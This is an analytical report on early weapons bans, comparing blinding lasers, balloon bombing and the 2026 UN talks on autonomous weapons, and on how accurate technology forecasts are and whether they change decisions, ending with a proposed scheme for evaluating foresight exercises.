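Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of blinding laser weapons at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists, military officers and lawyers. The experts had no victims of laser warfare to examine, but they knew how lasers damage the eye and how people cope with sudden blindness, so their findings did not depend on forecasting when armies would field the weapons. Doctors could not repair a burned retina. Goggles gave poor protection because they block only certain wavelengths, and soldiers would not know which ones to expect. People who suddenly lose their sight often become severely depressed and need long rehabilitation.

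Defenders of blinding lasers argued that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing one. The ICRC replied that armies would use lasers in addition to rifles and artillery. Most soldiers wounded by ordinary weapons survive and many recover, but a destroyed retina does not heal.

The US Defense Department opposed a ban for years, partly because it feared that soldiers would be accused of war crimes if a rangefinder accidentally injured someone. By 1995 Human Rights Watch was publicising the American programmes, members of Congress were objecting to them, and the Chinese sales suggested that American troops could become targets. On 1 September, Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October, and on 13 October states meeting in Vienna adopted the ban as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain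 Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Permanent blindness means an irreversible and uncorrectable loss that leaves a person's sight below 20/200 with both eyes open. Such a person cannot read at 20 feet what someone with normal sight reads at 200. The protocol leaves out a good deal:

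- It allows lasers that attack optical equipment, even if they incidentally blind the person using it.
- It covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, so a laser designed to blind people through binoculars falls outside the ban.
- It does not forbid weapons that dazzle people temporarily.
- States may still develop, make and store blinding lasers, and nobody inspects them.

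States must take feasible precautions against accidental blinding. Sweden and the ICRC had wanted a ban on blinding as a method of warfare, which would clearly have covered a soldier who deliberately aimed a rangefinder at someone's eyes.

### Five years without bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Aerial bombing was still almost entirely hypothetical. Austrian forces had floated bombs towards Venice on unmanned balloons in 1849, with little effect, and the Wright brothers' first powered flight was four years away.

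Delegates at first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day were too inaccurate to be useful, but that steerable aircraft might one day hit the decisive points of a battlefield and shorten wars.

The 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from the air lapsed in 1905. A 1907 declaration renewed it until a third peace conference, which never met. France, Germany and Russia did not sign the declaration, and it applied only in wars where every participant had accepted it. An Italian pilot dropped grenades on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and aircraft were bombing cities within weeks of the start of the First World War.

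The ban's five-year sunset clause worked badly. The ban came up for renewal just as the weapon was becoming useful, when the leading military powers had the most reason to let the ban lapse.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal expert meetings on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in 2014, 2015 and 2016. States then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let states work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised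 it during 30 days of formal meetings across three years.

The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so the description covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a category, such as tanks. In the final session, some delegations proposed a definition based on what a system was designed to do. The group did not adopt those proposals, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that only a system's capability matters, according to a United Nations transcript. The description therefore also covers a drone that can attack on its own, even if its owner always flies it by hand.

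Delegations also disagreed about human control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and suggested that states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Türkiye said that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

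The prohibitions in the December draft mostly restate existing law. For example, states may not use autonomous weapons if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. This could rule out an unpredictable system, but the draft names no type of weapon, and each state would decide whether its own systems were predictable enough.

The group adopted its report at the end of the session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report disappointing, but a sufficient basis for negotiations.

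The review conference in November had to decide whether those negotiations would begin. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

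1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.
3. Overnight, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two on Saturday morning, states were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
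5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, but the outcome is not in dispute. The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, Lex International's founder, who called it "pushing the can down the road".

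The Convention's consensus rule lets any member block a treaty, but the rule alone cannot explain the result, because states adopted the laser protocol under it too. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. ABC News reports activists' more cautious view that armies have used such drones in some instances but not yet widely. In the 2015 drone scenarios, by comparison, ten states had signed a treaty by June 2024.

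### Talks on other military AI

The expert group does not cover software that only advises commanders, even if they rely on it to choose targets. The UN held its first meeting on military AI as a whole in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants worried about faster decisions, errors in targeting and AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to sharing information. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Participants agreed on little except that further consultations would be useful.

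In October, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI that would bring together governments, companies and researchers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, was vague about what the forum would do. Related projects were to produce voluntary guidelines for industry and study the misuse of AI by armed groups. The forum belongs to a centre funded by all five major nuclear powers. Paying for research commits a government to much less than negotiating does, so the funding is weak evidence that any of them would accept a rule on military AI.

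### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many governments have a duty to look ahead even where no treaty deals with a particular weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers typically ask:

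1. Does a treaty already ban this weapon?
2. Would it by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately?
3. Can the armed forces use it lawfully in the situations they expect?
4. Which limits on its use would keep it lawful?

States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results. Only a minority of them are known to have a formal procedure. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. In 1988 an American review concluded that using lasers against people was lawful. It covered much the same weapons that the ICRC was considering, but no rule against blinding existed yet. A legal review tests a weapon against current law, so it cannot show whether the law needs to change.

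Legal reviews also rely on the weapon staying the same afterwards. A rifle does, but an army may update a drone's targeting software every month. The December draft therefore called for a new review after any modification with a "significant impact" on how the system finds and attacks targets. Whether an update counts as significant can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, each of ten updates raises that rate by a tenth, and lawyers require a new review only when the rate has risen by at least a quarter. If they compare each version with the one before, no update will trigger a review, even though the rate ends at 2.6 per cent. The third update will trigger one if they compare each version with the one they originally approved.

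Systems that learn in the field are even harder to review, because reviewers cannot test a version that does not exist yet. The December draft suggested preventing such systems from significantly changing their mission parameters without human intervention. An army could also freeze the software before each operation, but it would then react more slowly to an enemy's new decoys. Buyers can write such conditions into the contract. Officials in UNIDIR's regional consultations favoured legal reviews for some of the systems they considered buying.

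### Why the outcomes differed

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Limited, since other weapons could do most of the work | Low, but officers expected it to rise | High and rising |
| Definition | Narrow, based on what the weapon is designed to do | Broad, including unknown future methods | Broad, based on what the weapon can do |
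| Visible human harm | A distinctive, permanent injury | Mostly imagined | Wounds like those from other weapons |
| Civilian uses | Many for lasers, none for weapons that blind | Few at first, then aviation | Many for the drones and software |
| Ability to verify | No inspections, but doctors can recognise the injury | Bombing is easy to see | The same drone can fly with or without a pilot |

Diplomats banned only laser weapons designed to blind, which left rangefinders legal and met the Pentagon's main objection. A definition based on design would work badly for autonomous weapons, because an army could say it had designed a drone for human control and change the software later. The broader definition avoids that loophole, but it also covers systems that armed forces already rely on, such as some ships' missile defences, so a complete ban would require them to give up more.

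Verification is difficult for the same reason. An inspector who examines a drone before a war cannot tell what software it will run during one, and a bomb crater does not show whether a person chose the target. Inspectors could check mission records, but only if states kept and shared them. The laser protocol has no inspections, so states can agree to a ban without easy verification. They may care less about verification when they do not expect rivals to gain much by cheating.

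Relations between the major powers also matter. The United States and Russia were cooperating on arms control in 1995, but the 2026 review conference met during several wars.

### Did foresight cause the laser ban?

Supporters of anticipatory rules credit the expert meetings with preventing a cruel form of warfare. A rival explanation is that states gave up blinding lasers because they had little use for them. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or fog weakens the beam. The person firing it cannot easily tell whether an opponent is blind or pretending. The protocol still allowed nearly all the uses of lasers that armies valued, including rangefinding, bomb guidance and attacks on optical equipment. The United States also resisted a ban for four years after the meetings ended, so the medical evidence alone was not enough to persuade it.

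But the American government's lawyers had approved the use of lasers against people, the Army had paid for several programmes, and diplomats had resisted a ban for years. Governments had gone to Vienna mainly to strengthen the rules on landmines, and could not finish that work there. They were able to finish a laser protocol because Sweden and the ICRC had spent years on the evidence and possible wording. Without that work, Perry's change of policy might have led only to a national rule.

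The two explanations are therefore compatible. The weapon's limited value made the ban acceptable to governments, and the preparation let diplomats act when American policy changed. The balloon ban shows what can happen when a banned weapon becomes more useful. The laser ban may now face a similar test, because armies are buying powerful lasers to shoot down drones, and these could also blind people. If governments keep the ban when blinding an enemy would be easy and useful, it will be harder to attribute its survival to a lack of interest in the weapon.

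### How much a few cases can support

States can ban a weapon early even when a major power has built prototypes, as they did with blinding lasers. But an early ban does not guarantee that the weapon will go unused. Another declaration from the 1899 conference prohibited projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany argued that the declaration did not apply because its troops had fired no projectiles. The phrase "sole object" was also too narrow, and the laser protocol avoids that weakness by covering weapons for which blinding is only one function.

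These cases cannot show how often early bans work. Counting lasers as a success and balloons and gas as failures gives one success in three. Even if the three were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. But they are famous cases, and people tend to remember a weapon because a ban on it either clearly worked or clearly failed.

The three cases in the table are also too few to show which factor matters most, since five factors with two values each can combine in 32 ways. Military value fits all three outcomes, but relations between the powers might too, and it is easy to decide that a weapon had little value after states have given it up. To reduce that bias, researchers could list every serious proposal for an early ban since the 19th century, including those that failed. People who did not know the outcomes could then rate each weapon's value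 from documents written at the time.

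## Evidence on whether foresight is accurate and changes decisions

Researchers have checked many of the thousands of old technology forecasts, a much larger body of evidence than the few early weapons bans. But an accurate forecast is not always useful. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, counts a forecast as successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This is much harder to measure than accuracy, because there is no record of what officials would otherwise have decided.

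### Scoring old forecasts

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 81 forecasts that writers in the 1990s had made about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology earned a full score if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or begun using one, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber operations and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

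This is a high score for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, but the way Kott and Perconti selected forecasts helped raise it. They left out publications and statements too vague to score. They also turned claims that a technology might arrive "if sufficient progress is made" into claims that it would, so a cautious forecast got the same score as a confident one. In two cases, they included nearly opposite forecasts. For example, one writer expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another expected none, so one of them was almost certain to be right.

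Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger gap in their score, which does not count technologies nobody had forecast. Suppose 62 of the 81 forecast technologies arrived, along with another 62 that the forecasters had missed. The score would still be about 0.76, but an army that had prepared only for the forecast technologies would have been unprepared for half of what arrived.

A stricter rule gives much lower scores. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, passed a forecast only if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

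Much of the gap between 0.76 and 14 per cent may come from these rules. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that armies would have a certain sensor in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, because the sensor existed by 2020. It would fail under the stricter rule, which allows an error of about seven years (30 per cent of 24), because it was 15 years out. The first rule might be enough for a defence ministry that only wants to know which research to fund, but deciding when to replace its tanks requires the second.

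The stricter study also had gaps in its sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the research group verified 310 forecasts in its first project for the Pentagon. In a 2012 extension it verified 1,055, about half of the forecasts specific enough to check. The unverified half may have contained more failures, since an event that never happened leaves less evidence.

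Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time span made a significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

### One method or one document?

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by the same group, applied the 30 per cent rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. These forecasts covered the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. The group found 761 assessable forecasts in 16 documents and verified 435, of which 152 (35 per cent) passed. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and seven successes that came from a mixture of methods.

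| Method | Forecasts that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends, using numbers | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends, without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Expert opinion appears to be by far the least accurate method, but 60 of its 61 forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Accuracy also varied widely within a single method. Among the documents that extended numerical trends, 68 per cent of the forecasts in a NASA study of space technology were correct, compared with 20 per cent in a UN study of agriculture. The table therefore compares documents and subjects as much as methods.

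The choice of documents can change the result even when the rule stays the same. In Mullins's study, 37 per cent of the long-range technology forecasts passed, compared with 14 per cent in the earlier study. Accuracy in Mullins's study barely differed between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. This does not contradict the earlier finding that long-range forecasts are less accurate than short-range ones, because Mullins's study had no short-range forecasts.

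Two older reviews also put accuracy at roughly half or less. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to rate them, and it considered fewer than half good and timely. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, George Wise sorted checkable forecasts into 18 fields in 1976. The share that proved right ranged from 18 per cent for housing technology to 78 per cent for new materials, with a median of 45 per cent.

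### Why the records are hard to judge

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that Open Philanthropy had learned little from this study or earlier ones.

Vague wording made some forecasts hard to mark. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder, because the forecasters did not say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Mullins's group wrote a dictionary of vague terms to keep its marking consistent, but some statements were still puzzling. For example, the 1964 RAND study forecast that soldiers would have light rocket weapons by 1984,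 although the bazooka, which is such a weapon, had been in service since 1942.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that about 232 million people aged 14 or older would live in the United States by 2000. Mullins's group found two sources for the true figure, but they differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also notes that few forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check the calibration of the rest. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the trend, so a high score may only show that the questions were easy. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser does not find the group's model of such a guess convincing.

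The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking experts in 1988 and 1997 for the probabilities of events up to 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is some encouragement for arms control bodies that rely on specialists, but both subjects change slowly, and expertise may help less with a technology that changes every few months.

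### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Working through detailed scenarios may make experts' probability judgments less coherent. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts on Canada whether the country would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100 per cent. They then considered detailed paths that combined election results, referendums and economic downturns, and gave a probability to each. Those added up to 158 per cent on average, although only one of the outcomes could happen (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), argues that merely picturing an outcome made people take it seriously.

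Scaling the answers back to 100 per cent does not necessarily correct them. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 30 per cent chance of breaking up. The expert then considers four ways it could break up, giving each 15 per cent, and two ways it could survive, giving each 45 per cent. These add up to 150 per cent, so after scaling, the chance of a break-up is 60 ÷ 150, or 40 per cent. It has risen by a third without any new evidence, mainly because the expert imagined more ways for the country to break up.

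The exercise did the most harm to the experts who were usually the best forecasters. Tetlock calls them "foxes" because they combine many ideas, whereas "hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209 per cent. After they scaled these back, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. This is only one exercise, however. Canada also came close to a crisis in 1995, when Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point, so a high estimate was not obviously foolish.

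Other experiments have found benefits. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, an improvement for people who are overconfident. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded, such as "90 per cent survive" or "10 per cent die". Decisions in such an experiment have no real consequences, so their quality is a judgement about the choice, not a measured result.

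These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely than it is. People who had never considered that outcome may then plan for a wider range of possibilities, which was Schoemaker's explanation of why scenarios work, but people who had already given it a sensible probability will now overestimate it. Scenarios can therefore help people identify what might happen while making their probability estimates worse.

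A large randomised experiment suggests that scenario training that includes a warning about probabilities makes forecasts more accurate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) gave some forecasters about 45 minutes of training that encouraged them to consider more futures and warned them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent. These forecasters were more accurate than people with no training, but less accurate than people who had learned to use past frequencies and average several estimates.

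The improvement from scenario training was small and uneven. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training and 0.41 with scenario training. In the middle two weeks, both groups averaged 0.40. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the experiment cannot show whether the training would help a panel looking 20 years ahead.

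### Programmes that may have changed decisions

Governments that pay for foresight usually want better policy, and a forecasting score does not measure that. In 2006, Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan proposed a broader framework for evaluating national programmes. Evaluators using it ask whether the organisers ran the programme efficiently, what effects it had, and whether it was an appropriate thing for the state to do. The effects are the hardest to assess, because evaluators have to separate them from changes that would have happened anyway.

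Britain's Foresight programme shows how hard it is to tell whether foresight changes decisions. Researchers at the University of Manchester evaluated the programme in 2006 and concluded that it had met its objectives and informed national policy. One of its studies, published in 2004, examined how flooding could worsen over the century, and officials used it in preparing their next flood strategy. But severe floods in 2000 had already drawn ministers' attention to flooding. Without the study, the government might have adopted a similar strategy, a weaker one or none, and the evaluators had no comparison case to show which.

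Georghiou and Keenan, the evaluators, were not complete outsiders either, because their research group had run the programme's Delphi survey in the 1990s. Such overlap is common, because the people who know enough to evaluate foresight have often practised it. William Sutherland's team reviewed its own conservation scan, and *AI 2027* was graded by its own writers.

It is easy to ask participants whether an exercise helped them, but they can be wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Diplomats who enjoyed a workshop could be just as mistaken about its effect on their work.

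Studies of companies have larger samples and clearer results. In 2008, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how well European companies were prepared for change, and seven years later they compared the companies' performance. In their 2018 study, the best-prepared companies were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 per cent more. Because the assessment came first, the later profits cannot have paid for the foresight. However, good managers might both invest in foresight and run a profitable company for other reasons. If so, a badly managed company would gain little by copying only the foresight department.

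Assigning foresight help by lottery would provide better evidence. If 40 ministries wanted help and a government could afford it for only 20, it could choose the 20 at random and compare the two groups' decisions several years later. Officials would still have to agree beforehand on what counted as a better decision.

### When people act on a warning

Reflexivity makes the missing comparison a bigger problem, because a successful warning prevents the harm that would have confirmed it. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that many computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while others concluded that the repairs had worked.

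Countries that prepared less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But the comparison is not conclusive, because these countries depended less on computers than the United States did and benefited from repairs that American companies had made to software sold around the world.

Conditional forecasts give forecasters some protection against unfair scoring. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an accident with a certain weapon at 40 per cent without a new rule and 10 per cent with one. If states then adopt the rule, nobody can fairly mark the 40 per cent forecast as wrong, because it applied only without the rule.

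A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as Moore's Law did for computer chips. Sarma and colleagues see the same possibility in AI. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make officials complacent. Kott and Perconti's results may reflect a similar effect. By their most generous measure, a forecast was correct if it pointed to a field in which research had advanced and was still active, and 89 per cent of the forecasts met that standard. One of their sources was an Army project on future warfare, and the Army may have funded some of those fields because its officers had recommended them.

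### The state of AI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of human-level AI lack most of the checks that exist in older fields. Nobody can score forecasts of its arrival until it happens. They cite a 2015 analysis of 95 AI predictions, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. There is also no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

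The models behind many of the dates have also had little outside testing. A single person or team usually builds each model, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that these models receive the same kind of adversarial checking as climate and economic models, from institutions independent of the companies whose future the models predict.

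Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, along with the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates. They give specific dates their lowest rating. They rate the general shift highly partly because several independent methods have moved in the same direction. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead both groups to make the same mistakes.

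They recommend that governments use the forecasts to organise scenarios and prepare for several of them. They compare this to how defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This makes a government less dependent on any single date, but a ministry that cannot afford to prepare for every scenario still needs probabilities to decide which ones should get most of its money.

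### A scheme to adopt in advance

Organisers can avoid many of these problems at little cost if they plan the evaluation before the first meeting:

1. **Record predictions.** Participants write down what they expect, with a probability, a date and a source that will settle the answer. The organisers add the forecast that a simple rule would give, such as no change.
2. **Ask before and after.** Everyone answers the same questions privately at the start and at the end. Once the outcomes are known, an evaluator scores both sets, which shows whether the discussion made people more or less accurate.
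3. **Name a decision.** The organisers identify one choice that the exercise should inform, who will make it and when. That person writes down beforehand what they would do without the exercise, which is the nearest available substitute for the missing comparison.
4. **Set a follow-up date.** The organisers reserve money for an outsider to mark the predictions, find out what happened to the decision and list important developments that nobody had foreseen.

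Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that numerical forecasts lost accuracy when researchers converted them into broad verbal categories such as "likely". The roboticist Rodney Brooks shows how simple a record of forecasts can be. In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), he reviewed dated predictions he had published a year earlier about self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050. He leaves the original text unedited, including typing errors, and intends to review it every January. However, he marks his own predictions, so an organiser who copies the format should find another marker.

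Accuracy is not the main aim of every foresight exercise. *How accurate are your forecasts* (Hines, 2009) looks back at a book about 2025 that 18 organisations sponsored in the 1990s. The sponsors knew that futurists offer a range of forecasts, but insisted on a single "best shot". Even so, the project was meant to change how they thought. The second and third steps would have shown whether it did.

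The UN could try the scheme with the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which has asked to return to military technology. The named decision could be whether the Secretary-General should propose a permanent body to monitor science, an idea the Board considered but left out of its recommendations. Before the first session, the Secretary-General's office would record its current view on this, and each Board member would privately answer about ten questions, such as how likely it is that a government will confirm by the end of 2030 that one of its weapons killed someone without human approval. Members would answer again after the last session, and a university not involved in the exercise would score both sets of answers in early 2031.

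The organisers could also test the futures wheel by choosing five of ten technologies at random for wheels and having members discuss the other five in the usual way. One exercise would produce far too few predictions to show a difference in accuracy. If wheels raised the share of correct yes-or-no predictions from 50 to 60 per cent, an evaluator would need nearly 400 questions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To collect that many, UNIDIR, the treaty bodies and national governments would have to use the same form for years and pool their results.

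Some diplomats would be reluctant to take part, since a written estimate that an ally will break a treaty could be embarrassing. The organisers could publish only the group's median answers and keep the individual ones anonymous.
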